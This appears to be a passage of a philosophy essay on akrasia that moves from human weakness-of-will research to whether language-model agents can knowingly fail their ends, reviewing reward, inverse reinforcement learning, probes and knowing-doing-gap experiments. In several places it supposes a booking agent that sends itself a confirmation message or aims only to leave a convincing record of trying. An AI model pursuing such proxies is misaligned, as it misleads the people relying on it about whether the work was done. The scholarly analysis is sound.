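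Even if she has the capacity to resist, it is puzzling what would move her to use it if, at five to six, she most wants to avoid the drill. Sripada (2012), in *How Is Willpower Possible?*, considers two earlier answers. Jeanette Kennett and Smith think self-control need not involve an action, so nothing has to motivate it. Mele thinks she can take some ancillary action that helps her to resist. Sripada argues that both answers allow for too few kinds of self-control, and suggests that the mind is divided. If so, Davidson's talk of what a person "wants more" is too simple, since different parts of her could want different things more.

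### When temptation changes the judgement

These accounts all suppose that the woman's judgement stays the same while her motivation changes. Richard Holton doubts that this usually happens. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he takes weakness of will to be giving up a resolution too readily, which he distinguishes from akrasia. He describes a man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop but gives in each time to a rare steak. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is akratic, but we wouldn't normally call him weak-willed.

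Holton thinks that resolutions are intentions whose function is to withstand desires we expect to have later. They work because we don't reconsider them. Someone can remind herself of her resolution to ring without reopening the matter, but if she starts asking whether she should really ring today, her desire may overwhelm her judgement. It may instead corrupt her judgement, so that she does what she now thinks best but wouldn't have thought best in a cooler moment. Or it may move her so fast that she doesn't judge at all. In his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton calls the corruption of judgement "judgement shift" and treats it as central to temptation. Neil Levy also defends a judgement-shift account in The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* (2019).

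Much of the evidence comes from experiments with children. Walter Mischel and his colleagues told children that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. Children begin to be able to wait at about four or five, and almost all can by six. Children who could see the reward for waiting did far worse than those who couldn't, although Mischel had expected that seeing it would help. Children who could see the reward for giving in did equally badly. The children who succeeded in waiting covered their eyes, sang to themselves or made up games, and one took a nap.

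According to Holton, seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. But Sinhababu's view that vividness strengthens a desire explains the result equally well. A child who rings the bell may have decided that one cookie now is better than two later, or she may still think that two would be better but want the one in front of her too much to wait.

*Why Not Wait?*, Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller's 1983 study of delayed rewards, comes closer to separating these explanations because it looked at how the children judged the rewards. Holton reports that concentrating on the benefits of waiting made the children more likely to give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits to be less valuable. This happened only when the rewards for waiting and for giving in were broadly comparable. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen their resolve.

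This is evidence that temptation changes beliefs about value, at least when the choice is close. A child whose judgement has shifted is not akratic, because she does what she now thinks best. If she has also dropped her intention to wait, she is not instrumentally incoherent either. The woman thinks her tooth is worth much more than an evening without pain, so her judgement may be harder to shift than that of a child choosing between two similar treats. Cases with a large gap in value are probably the best places to look for knowing failure, though people may give in less often in them.

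Even so, the result doesn't show what had changed in the children. A child who says that the bigger reward isn't so good after all may be reporting what she thinks it is worth or how much she wants it just then. One would need to ask her about both. To learn her judgement, for instance, one could ask whether another child ought to wait for the same reward. If she said yes and then rang the bell herself, her judgement would seem not to have changed.

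Holton also argues that people keep their resolutions by using a separate faculty of will-power, which tires like a muscle. Sticking to a resolution feels like an effort, and people's pulse and blood pressure show signs of effort when they control themselves. Reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed. Holton thinks it is simpler to suppose that tiredness weakens one ability than that it strengthens every bad desire at once.

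The laboratory evidence that self-control tires like a muscle has since become much weaker. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues published a test in which 23 laboratories gave 2,141 people either a task meant to use up their self-control or one that wasn't, followed by a second task that required it. The two groups differed on the second task by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, which was too small to distinguish from no difference. This removes one of the better reasons for thinking that the capacity to stick to resolutions runs down with use, but it doesn't refute the claim that people have such a capacity.

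### Preferences that reverse with time

A person's preferences can also change merely because time passes. In The Brains Blog roundtable, Nora Heinzelmann argues that theories of delay discounting describe weak-willed behaviour well and predict when someone's preferences will reverse. The usual formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k measures how steeply the person discounts delays, and V is what the reward is worth to her now. Because of the shape of the curve, psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

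Suppose that k is 1 per day. This is far steeper than most people's discounting of money, but it keeps the sums simple. Someone can have either a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 12. Their present values change as follows:

| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Day 4 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Day 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Day 9 | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

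For the first week she prefers to wait for the larger reward. On day 7 she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the smaller one. The rewards stay the same, but as both get closer, the value she places on the nearer one grows by a larger factor.

If she instead discounted rewards by the same percentage for each day of delay, this could not happen. Suppose each day reduced a reward's value by a tenth. On day 10, the reward of 15 would be worth 15 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 12.15, which is more than 10. On any earlier day, both values would be smaller by the same proportion, so she would always prefer to wait.

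An experiment James Mazur ran with pigeons in 1987 supported the hyperbolic formula. A pigeon could peck one key for two seconds' access to grain after a fixed delay, or another for six seconds' access after a longer one. Mazur adjusted the longer delay until the pigeon seemed indifferent, and a hyperbola fitted the results better than a constant daily percentage would have. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green had already shown in 1972 that pigeons can commit themselves to a larger, later reward. Their pigeons always took a small amount of grain at once over a larger amount four seconds later, but when they had to choose well in advance, they often pecked a key that made only the larger amount available, so they could not take the smaller one later.

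People reverse their preferences too. In a field experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998, 200 people chose between healthy and unhealthy snacks to receive a week later, and could change their minds when the snacks arrived. They chose far more unhealthy snacks for immediate eating than they had in advance. Because the same people chose twice, this is better evidence of a change over time than people's answers on a single occasion about near and distant rewards.

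Not everyone changes in this way, however. In *Time Consistency* (2015), Yoram Halevy asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and asked them again some weeks afterwards. At least half chose consistently over time. About half of the others had shown no special attraction to immediate payments at first, so a simple discount curve doesn't explain why they changed.

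A reversal of this kind, like a broken resolution, violates no norm about how a person's attitudes fit together at one time. There is no day on which she intends to get the larger reward and believes that she must now refuse the smaller one, but does not intend to refuse it. One may still think something is wrong with being so divided over time. She could also foresee the change and guard against it, as the pigeons did.

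The curve is therefore good evidence of changing desires, but not direct evidence about judgement. Researchers usually infer V from people's choices. If V also measures what the person thinks best, the reversal is another case of judgement shift. If she thinks throughout that 15 on day 12 is better, and only her wanting changes, she is akratic on day 10. The same choices are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask people, just before they took the smaller reward, whether they still thought it the worse choice and whether they still intended to wait.

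### Working for food that one no longer wants

Experiments on habit go further, suggesting that an action can continue when neither judgement nor desire supports it. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some made 100 rewarded presses and others 500. He then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so they no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, he let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets.

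The test had to leave out the pellets, because rats that received them could have learned afresh that pressing now brought something nasty. Without them, the rats had to rely on what they had already learned about the lever and the food. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less if Adams had made them sick, but those that had made 500 pressed about as much as if they still liked the pellets.

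Psychologists usually distinguish a goal-directed action from a habit by whether it weakens when the animal no longer wants the result. A goal-directed action weakens because it depends on what the animal wants and on what it has learned the action will bring. A habit depends on the situation, so the sight of the lever is enough to trigger pressing. If the overtrained rats pressed out of habit, they are a counterexample to the strongest-desire view, since they had no remaining desire for the food that could explain why they worked for it.

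Long training does not always have this effect, even in rats. Yutaka Kosaki and Anthony Dickinson reported in 2010 that when rats had learned two actions, each for a different food, they still pressed less for the devalued food after long training. Having a choice seems to make rats keep track of what each action produces.

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to find the same effect in people in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons for M&Ms and corn chips, some during one day of training and others over three days. They then ate their fill of one of the foods. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that food, while those with three days kept pressing.

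Later attempts have had mixed results. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training, including two independent attempts to replicate the 2009 result. Eva Pool and colleagues then organised a larger test across four laboratories, with a preregistered analysis plan. Their results, published in 2022, showed no overall effect of the amount of training. A further analysis suggested that training might make less stressed people more habitual, but it was not planned in advance, so the finding needs a new test.

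Rani Gera and colleagues had more success in 2023 outside the laboratory. Their participants could open a smartphone app at any hour to win rewards. People who had used the app for longer were less sensitive to a reward losing its value, as the theory predicts. A few short laboratory sessions may be too little, or too unlike ordinary life, to produce a habit that people act on.

Another possibility is that people form habits quickly but override them when they have time. To test this, Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols for up to four days, then changed which keys were correct. Participants pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but when they had to respond within about half a second, those with long practice often pressed the old ones. Hardwick and colleagues propose that a symbol triggers the preparation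 of a habitual response, which people can replace before they make it.

Researchers also disagree on how to measure a habit. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Stephan Nebe and colleagues found that people repeated responses they had often made before, even when those responses had not been more rewarding. But this tendency had little relation to people's scores on tests that changed the value of a reward, and neither measure predicted the habits people reported in everyday life. Someone who keeps pressing a button for a food after eating her fill may also have an ordinary reason. Pressing it takes almost no effort, she may want the food again later, or she may think the experimenter expects her to go on.

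The rat experiments are still good evidence that neither belief nor desire always controls action, and the experiments with time pressure suggest that this is sometimes true of people. But the overtrained rat keeps taking the means to something it no longer wants, whereas the woman still has her end and doesn't take the means. Davidson also counts only intentional actions as akratic, and it is doubtful that a response someone makes before she can stop it is intentional. A closer human parallel is someone who sets out for the dentist and finds herself driving to work because she wasn't paying attention. She will probably turn round when she notices. The woman by the phone has been paying attention, so habit could explain her silence only if it can keep controlling someone who is aware of it and has time to stop it, which neither set of experiments shows.

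## What belief, end and failure mean for a learned policy

Suppose the woman with the infected tooth leaves the booking to a software agent, a language model that can read her messages and make calls. At five to six, it writes in its working notes that the surgery takes calls until six and that only treatment booked today will save the tooth. It then issues the command "wait". If a person had written those notes and done nothing, we would suspect a knowing failure. With the agent, we first have to work out what its beliefs and ends are, if it has any.

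### Policy, reward and training objective

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For a language-model agent, the situation is the text in front of it, and the action is the text it produces next, which may include a command such as "ring the surgery". In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the policy's behaviour with a number called the reward. The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm is designed to increase, usually the policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm runs the policy, computes the reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. After training, the policy usually runs without a reward.

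Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the reward that shapes a policy need not be what the policy aims at. If so, a policy that scores badly need not have failed by its own standards. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the AI to bin the rubbish, but it may leave the AI with no tendency to press the button itself, even once the AI can predict what the button does.

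Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward as much as for getting reward itself. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, policies that head for red objects do as well as policies that head for the goal. Suppose that in the booking agent's training, every successful booking ended with a confirmation message, and the agent now sends itself a confirmation message and stops. It scores nothing, but if its end was to get a confirmation message, it took an effective means to that end, and the failure is the trainers' rather than its own.

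For some learning algorithms, there are proofs that training ends with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems don't apply to realistic agents, because they require an agent to try every action at least once, and a realistic agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Even where the theorems apply, they establish what the policy does but not whether it has ends, since a printed table of the best action in each situation would collect just as much reward without having any.

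Turner accepts that a policy could come to aim at reward, and limits the argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of its environment. These limits are in dispute. A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, which has already been trained on a good deal of text about rewards. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in using reward to model natural agents, since we want it to be both a simple learning signal and what the agent is trying to achieve. Reward may sometimes be both, but we can't assume that it is.

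### Ends read off behaviour

If we can identify an agent's end only from its behaviour, the agent cannot fail to pursue that end. On the strongest-desire view, the agent waited, so it most wanted to wait. Revealed preference has the same problem in people. Every policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so even an agent that typed gibberish all afternoon would count as optimal.

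A Humean can do better by looking for something in the machine that functions as a desire. In a traditional chess program, the scores it gives to the positions it can reach do this, and it plays the move that leads to the best one. It may play badly because its scores are poor or because it searches too few moves ahead, but it doesn't play a move that it has scored below another, so all its failures are mistakes in Korsgaard's sense. A language model has no labelled list of scores like this, so researchers have to infer what it values.

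Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it achieves little unless we already know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, every reward function fits when paired with a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

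The booking agent's one decision at five to six is enough to show the problem:

| Planner | Reward for waiting | Reward for ringing | Action | Loss by its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest-scoring action | 1 | 0 | wait | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 | 0 | wait | 1 |
| Indifferent: waits whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | wait | 0 |

If the agent is rational, it has done exactly what it wanted. If it is anti-rational, it fails by its own standard every time it acts, and if it is indifferent, it has no ends that it could fail to achieve. Watching the agent in many other situations wouldn't help us choose between these descriptions, because we could construct all three again from whatever it did there.

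Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among the three descriptions above by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of the three takes only a little more code than the policy itself. So all three are about as simple as a description that fits can be.

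Simplicity also can't separate a sensible description from its reverse. Suppose we describe the booking agent as wanting to save the tooth and being rather forgetful. If we reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it, we get an agent that wants the tooth lost and is bad at losing it. It behaves the same way, and the program is hardly any longer. These results depend on which programming language we use to measure length, though Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable one would do. They also argue, without proving it, that the descriptions people find sensible are much more complex than the three in the table. A sensible description of a person would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

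They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards and planners, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption, which they seem to share with most of us, is that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that one wanted to fail. People presumably rely on many such assumptions when they agree that the woman by the phone wants to keep her tooth. It is less clear that we may rely on them for a language model, which has no body and has never feared dental treatment.

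### Rewards from imperfect agents

Later researchers have made progress mostly by supplying the missing assumptions. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, using keys that each open one door. Sometimes it uses up its keys and can no longer reach the gem it wants. The method can treat this as a bad plan rather than as evidence that the agent wanted another gem, because it assumes a planner that considers distance and ignores doors. If the agent had foreseen the locked door and walked on anyway, a method that allowed only for short-sightedness would misdescribe it.

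Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people behave optimally apart from random noise. What people want is related to what they do in a much more complicated way, so any assumption about that relation will always be partly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount delayed rewards at a constant rate, which doesn't fit people whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better assumptions reduced them.

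The most direct approach is to state in advance how irrational an agent might be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set an upper bound on how far each agent falls short of its best, and keep every reward consistent with that bound. If we assume that the booking agent loses at most 0.3 by waiting, ringing may be better than waiting, but by no more than 0.3. If we assume it loses nothing, waiting must be at least as good as ringing. Evidence from more agents can rule out more rewards. Under some conditions, this method can recover the right set of rewards even if no agent behaves nearly optimally.

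This is useful if we know roughly how skilled the agents are, but it can't tell us whether the booking agent failed by its own standards, because it takes a limit on the agent's failure as an input. A reward that treats all actions alike also passes every test of this kind, so we need another reason to exclude it. Other recent work keeps the older assumption. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, assumes that players are at least approximately optimal.

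Behaviour can be much more informative if we know the possible ends in advance. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a small language model play 36 characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They then trained classifiers on labelled examples. The classifiers identified the motivation at least 98 per cent of the time but the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing. Someone who helps a stranger may be kind or may expect a favour in return, and the act looks the same. The outlooks, which Starace and Soule call "belief systems", aren't beliefs about how the world is, so the result doesn't show that beliefs about the world are hard to infer.

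Nobody has a list of the booking agent's possible ends that identifies the right one. We also can't assume that its end is the one in its instructions, because a model told to have an end may not act on it. When a model playing one of Starace and Soule's evil characters was offered power over helpless prisoners, it reported the abuse to higher authorities. Starace and Soule think the model's safety training probably explains such choices.

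So the command "wait" isn't enough to show that the booking agent knowingly failed. We would also need evidence that it believed it had to ring and that saving the tooth was its end. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out finding such evidence, since it concerns what we can infer from a policy's behaviour, and researchers can also look inside the model.

### Reports, probes and other choices

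The model's own reports are the easiest evidence to collect. We could ask the booking agent whether the surgery is still open, or read its notes. But a model can use one computation to answer a question and another to choose an action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects its model's reports in separate runs and leaves them out when calculating whether the model's actions fit its beliefs. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, because it need not describe the computation that produces the action. Reports about ends are even less reliable. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who fail to do something often say they meant to, so a model may say the same whether or not it had the end.

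Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If a probe can predict from the agent's activations whether the surgery is open, the model contains that information in some form, but this doesn't show that the information influences the agent's actions. A flexible enough probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

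Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They had a language model from OpenAI navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model may have falsely believed that it needed the key, collecting keys may have become a further end, or it may have been following something like the habit of a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. The moves are consistent with all three explanations. If a probe showed that the model correctly represented the door as missing, that would count against the false belief but wouldn't distinguish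 an end from a habit.

The remaining evidence is what the agent does on other occasions. If it books treatment in nearly every similar case, that is evidence that it had the end this time too. Okcu and colleagues use a version of inverse reinforcement learning that looks one step ahead. They score each state of a maze using the model's activations, and assume that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to higher-scoring states. They then adjust how the scores are calculated so that they predict the model's moves as well as possible.

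This method assumes that the agent's choices usually follow its values. An agent that went wrong in the same way every time would seem to value going wrong. The method can therefore detect a failure only as an exception, much as we could credit the woman with a decision to save her tooth only because she usually carries out her decisions. Some apparent failures may also be errors in the estimated values. The values that Okcu and colleagues estimated predicted fewer than half of the moves in states they hadn't used for fitting.

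We also cannot learn everything about an agent's beliefs by watching more of its choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new setting, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides it. The case for a knowing failure is strongest when a report, a probe and the agent's other choices all agree, because they have different weaknesses.

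### Splitting regret into two parts

Once we have estimates of beliefs and values, Okcu and colleagues have a formula that separates not knowing what to do from not doing what one's beliefs and values favour:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect state information

Expected regret is how much worse the emitted action is than the best action in each state the agent might be in, averaged over the agent's estimated belief. The belief-action gap is how much worse the emitted action is than the best single action given that belief. The value of perfect state information is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before acting.

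Suppose there are two ways to book, and only one is working. Action a is to ring, which pays 1 in the first state, where the phone line works, and nothing in the second. Action b is to fill in the web form, which pays 1 in the second state, where the form works, and nothing in the first. The agent gives the first state a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If it emits b:

- Expected regret is 0.8 × (1 − 0) + 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0.8.
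- The belief-action gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, since ringing has an expected value of 0.8 and the form only 0.2.
- The value of perfect state information is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, since an agent that knew the state would always get 1, and the best it can expect without knowing is 0.8.

If the agent rings instead, its expected regret is 0.2 and its gap is zero. It has done the best it could given its beliefs, though it might have done better with more information. If the line turns out to be dead, the agent has made a mistake, like Korsgaard's drinker with the vinegar. The gap is meant to measure the part of the loss that isn't due to the agent's uncertainty.

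But the gap is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the probe exaggerated the agent's confidence and the agent actually considered the two states equally likely, the form would be as good a choice as ringing and the gap would be zero. If the agent instead valued a booking through the form at 5, perhaps because the form also sends the woman a reminder, the form would have an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is better than ringing.

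Even with perfect estimates, a gap wouldn't amount to instrumental incoherence, because the formula doesn't represent intentions. The agent might have no settled end, or the action might have been a slip. Language models often choose their output partly at random, so an agent that strongly favoured ringing could still occasionally emit "fill in the form", like the soldier who knows his right from his left but turns the wrong way. Okcu and colleagues use words such as "belief" and "preference" for what they measure, but say that these shouldn't be taken as evidence of intentionality.

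### Tests for commitment

On the Kantian view, the agent must commit itself to saving the tooth before it can fail to carry out that commitment. Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" in a much weaker sense, to mean the point in a model's written reasoning after which its preferred action stops changing. In their experiments, adding one sentence in favour of another action often changed the preference. Korsgaard's kind of commitment must continue to bind the agent even when it is tempted to act otherwise. Wallace's version requires only a plan, so it is easier to apply to a machine.

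The most direct test is to point out the incoherence and see what the agent does. We could tell the booking agent that it was trying to save the tooth, that it wrote in its notes that only a call before six would do so, and that it has just waited. The agent could repair the incoherence by ringing, or by giving up the end along with the plans that depended on it, such as the transfer to pay for treatment. If it apologised, agreed that it must ring and waited again, its notes would look less like a plan and more like text that people typically write in such notes.

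This test needs a control, because language models tend to go along with what they read. We could make the same complaint to an agent that has already booked the treatment. If it apologises and books a second appointment, it is only following the latest message. An agent that instead replies that the treatment is already booked shows some grasp of how its means relate to its end.

We could also change the available means. If an agent intends to save the tooth and the phone line goes dead, it should try the web form or an emergency clinic. If the dentist says that the tooth has healed, it should stop calling. The mazes of Arghal and colleagues include a similar test. The model usually left the useless key alone, so it mostly took means only when they served its assigned end.

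It also matters whether the agent could have acted. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from small tasks and then measures how far it uses them in a larger one. If the booking agent makes calls without difficulty when that is all we ask of it, we can't excuse its failure to call as we would if the phone line were dead. But we can't tell from a low score whether an agent has an end and fails to pursue it or never had the end.

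Finally, a commitment should survive an interruption. We could give the agent an unrelated job at half past five and see whether it comes back to the tooth. Some experiments can't test this. In the mazes of Okcu and colleagues, the model sees the whole maze at each step but has no record of its earlier moves, so it has to work out any plan again. An agent that keeps notes can do better, but then it's unclear how much of the commitment is in the notes. We could test this by secretly changing the line "save the tooth" to "let the tooth go". A woman who found this in her own diary would be astonished. If the agent simply cancelled the dentist appointment, it would be hard to say that it had been committed to anything beyond following its notes.

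### The case against policies that will

Someone could accept all these tests and still deny that any current policy wills anything. One reason is that its ends seem to come and go with its instructions. The model in Starace and Soule's experiment played 36 characters with equal readiness, and none of their ends was obviously its own. An employee also takes on ends from her employer, but she has other ends that may lead her to refuse, and she keeps them when she goes home.

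A follower of Korsgaard could add that training causes a policy to produce certain outputs, whereas an agent gives herself a law and follows it. This is less convincing, because people's decisions have causes too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that some neural mechanism produces our own speech, and asks instead whether a model speaks for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe the other person may be able to tell us. If the booking agent asks which tooth hurts, it may be trying to find out, or it may only be producing the question that usually comes next in such conversations. To tell which, we need to know whether the answer affects what it does.

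In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet important conditions from several leading theories of representation. They treat whether the models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require as a separate question. An agent doesn't seem to have such dispositions if it would ring after one wording of a request but wait after another with the same meaning.

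However, intentions may require less than the Kantian thinks. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Such attributions explain what people do but not what apples do. The paper argues that they also help to explain how language models can use new names to refer to things, which would be evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, the booking agent might well intend to save the tooth. But a knowing failure fits the supposed intention badly, so an interpretationist would need the agent's other behaviour to fit it very well.

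Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer to what a system's goal is. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. The booking agent's goal might be to save the tooth, to book an appointment, or to leave a convincing record of having tried. Waiting at five to six is a failure on the first two descriptions, but not on the third. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong, since further tests could separate some of these goals. For example, we could see what the agent does when it can book without leaving a record. But they are right that we have to specify the end before we can say that the agent failed to pursue it.

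The denial that a learned policy wills its ends is most convincing for a policy that keeps no record of its plans and changes course when someone rewords a request. It would be less convincing for one that corrected real incoherences, ignored false complaints about incoherence and returned to its task after an interruption. The maze experiments don't test for all of this, so they give little reason to think that their models will their ends in Korsgaard's sense. Michael Smith's account of irrationality requires only a desire and a belief about means that fail to combine. If a model's estimated values and beliefs clearly favour one action and it reliably takes another, that would be some evidence of a similar failure, whether or not the model wills anything.

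## What experiments on language models show

Several research groups have looked for a "knowing-doing gap", in which a language model works out the right action and then takes a different one. They have found many cases, mostly in small models playing simple games. It is less clear whether any of these models failed in the way the woman with the tooth seems to, because a false belief, a different end or a slip would explain many of the results equally well.

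### Buttons the model would not try

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a gambling game called a bandit problem. A player has fifty presses to share among several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, which the player doesn't know. To collect as much as possible, she has to divide her presses between buttons that have paid well and buttons she knows little about.

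Their models came from Google's Gemma 2 family, which dates from 2024. To measure the gap, they told the largest one, with 27 billion parameters, to follow the upper-confidence-bound rule. The rule gives each button a score and tells the player to press the button with the highest:

score = m + √(2 ln t / n)

Here m is the button's average payout so far, n is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the number of presses on all buttons. Suppose after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.8 over 15 presses and blue has averaged 0.6 over 5. Red scores 0.8 + 0.63 = 1.43 and blue scores 0.6 + 1.09 = 1.69. Blue scores higher because the player knows less about it, so the player presses blue next. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

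The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of fifty steps. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87 per cent of its reasoning was correct. But after reasoning correctly, it usually made the greedy choice, pressing the best button it had already tried when the rule favoured another. Schmied and colleagues give the share of greedy choices as 64 per cent in their introduction and 58 per cent in their results, where the model chose the right button only 21 per cent of the time. The two figures for greedy choices roughly agree if the 58 per cent is a share of all steps, since 58 is about 67 per cent of 87.

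Under these definitions, every greedy choice was a failure to try a new button, because once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of all, and the researchers count pressing it as correct. A model that settles on green after ten presses and never tries orange can fail in this way forty more times, so the high percentage may reflect one persistent tendency more than many separate lapses. In another experiment, the researchers made the model try every button at the start, and it then played almost as well as the rule.

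The example response the researchers print doesn't look much like a knowing failure. The model has pressed only the blue and green buttons. It writes that the others have infinite scores and that it will explore them later, then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. The action fits the stated conclusion, but that conclusion is false and contradicts what the model has just written. This is close to the failure Binkley's version of cognitivism describes, in which someone accepts the premises but doesn't draw the conclusion that follows. Random sampling can't explain the response, because the researchers had the model choose its most probable word at every step.

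The model may also have had a different end. It was supposed to follow the rule, but the point of a bandit game is to collect reward, and in a short game following the rule can reduce reward. In ordinary games with twenty buttons and fifty presses, the two larger Gemma models lost less reward than the rule did. The researchers are surely right to attribute this to the shortness of the game, but a player who cared about reward and knew the game was short might leave some buttons alone for the same reason.

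Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on their own written reasoning, strengthening the reasoning and choices that led to high payouts. Both models lost less reward afterwards. In games with ten buttons, the smaller one tried 12 per cent more of them. It also copied the most frequent button in its history less often. When that button had appeared up to ten extra times, the model chose it 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent before training.

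They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, which is a plausible inference from better play. But they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and report the effects of training on the smaller ones. In one variant, they gave the model an extra point during training for each untried button it pressed, and the share of buttons it tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This may have improved its play by teaching it to favour new buttons, without making it any better at acting on its scores.

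*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and two models that were still small, at 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on only 13.7 per cent of steps, and on those steps it chose the right button 41.6 per cent of the time. PaperGuide-7B reasoned correctly on 16.5 per cent of steps and then chose the right button 50.3 per cent of the time. A player choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so neither model made much use of its correct reasoning. Their main problem, though, was that they seldom reasoned correctly.

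### Newer models and different gaps

More recent work has found the gap in much larger models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether agents can tell that a task needs an external tool, and whether they then use one. It measured the gap as the percentage of tasks on which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, minus the percentage on which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that all needed a tool, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, and 1.96 for the version that reasons at length before acting.

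This test comes closer to the instrumental norm than the bandit game does. The agent has a task, judges that it needs a tool to complete it, and doesn't use the tool. If it still holds that judgement when it acts, and completing the task is its end, it seems to be failing much as the woman does. Reasoning at length apparently helps a model act on a judgement it has already made. But a difference near zero doesn't show that such failures are rare. A model that judged correctly but acted wrongly on 22 per cent of tasks, and judged wrongly but acted correctly on 20 per cent, would also score 2.

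*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that the knowing-doing gap was the largest source of error in every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. It also argues that several failures produce the gap: a model may not combine the facts it has, may be distracted by an irrelevant cue, or may choose the wrong next sub-goal. To separate these failures, the study uses questions whose answers together determine the right action, then rewrites the situation to see which changes help.

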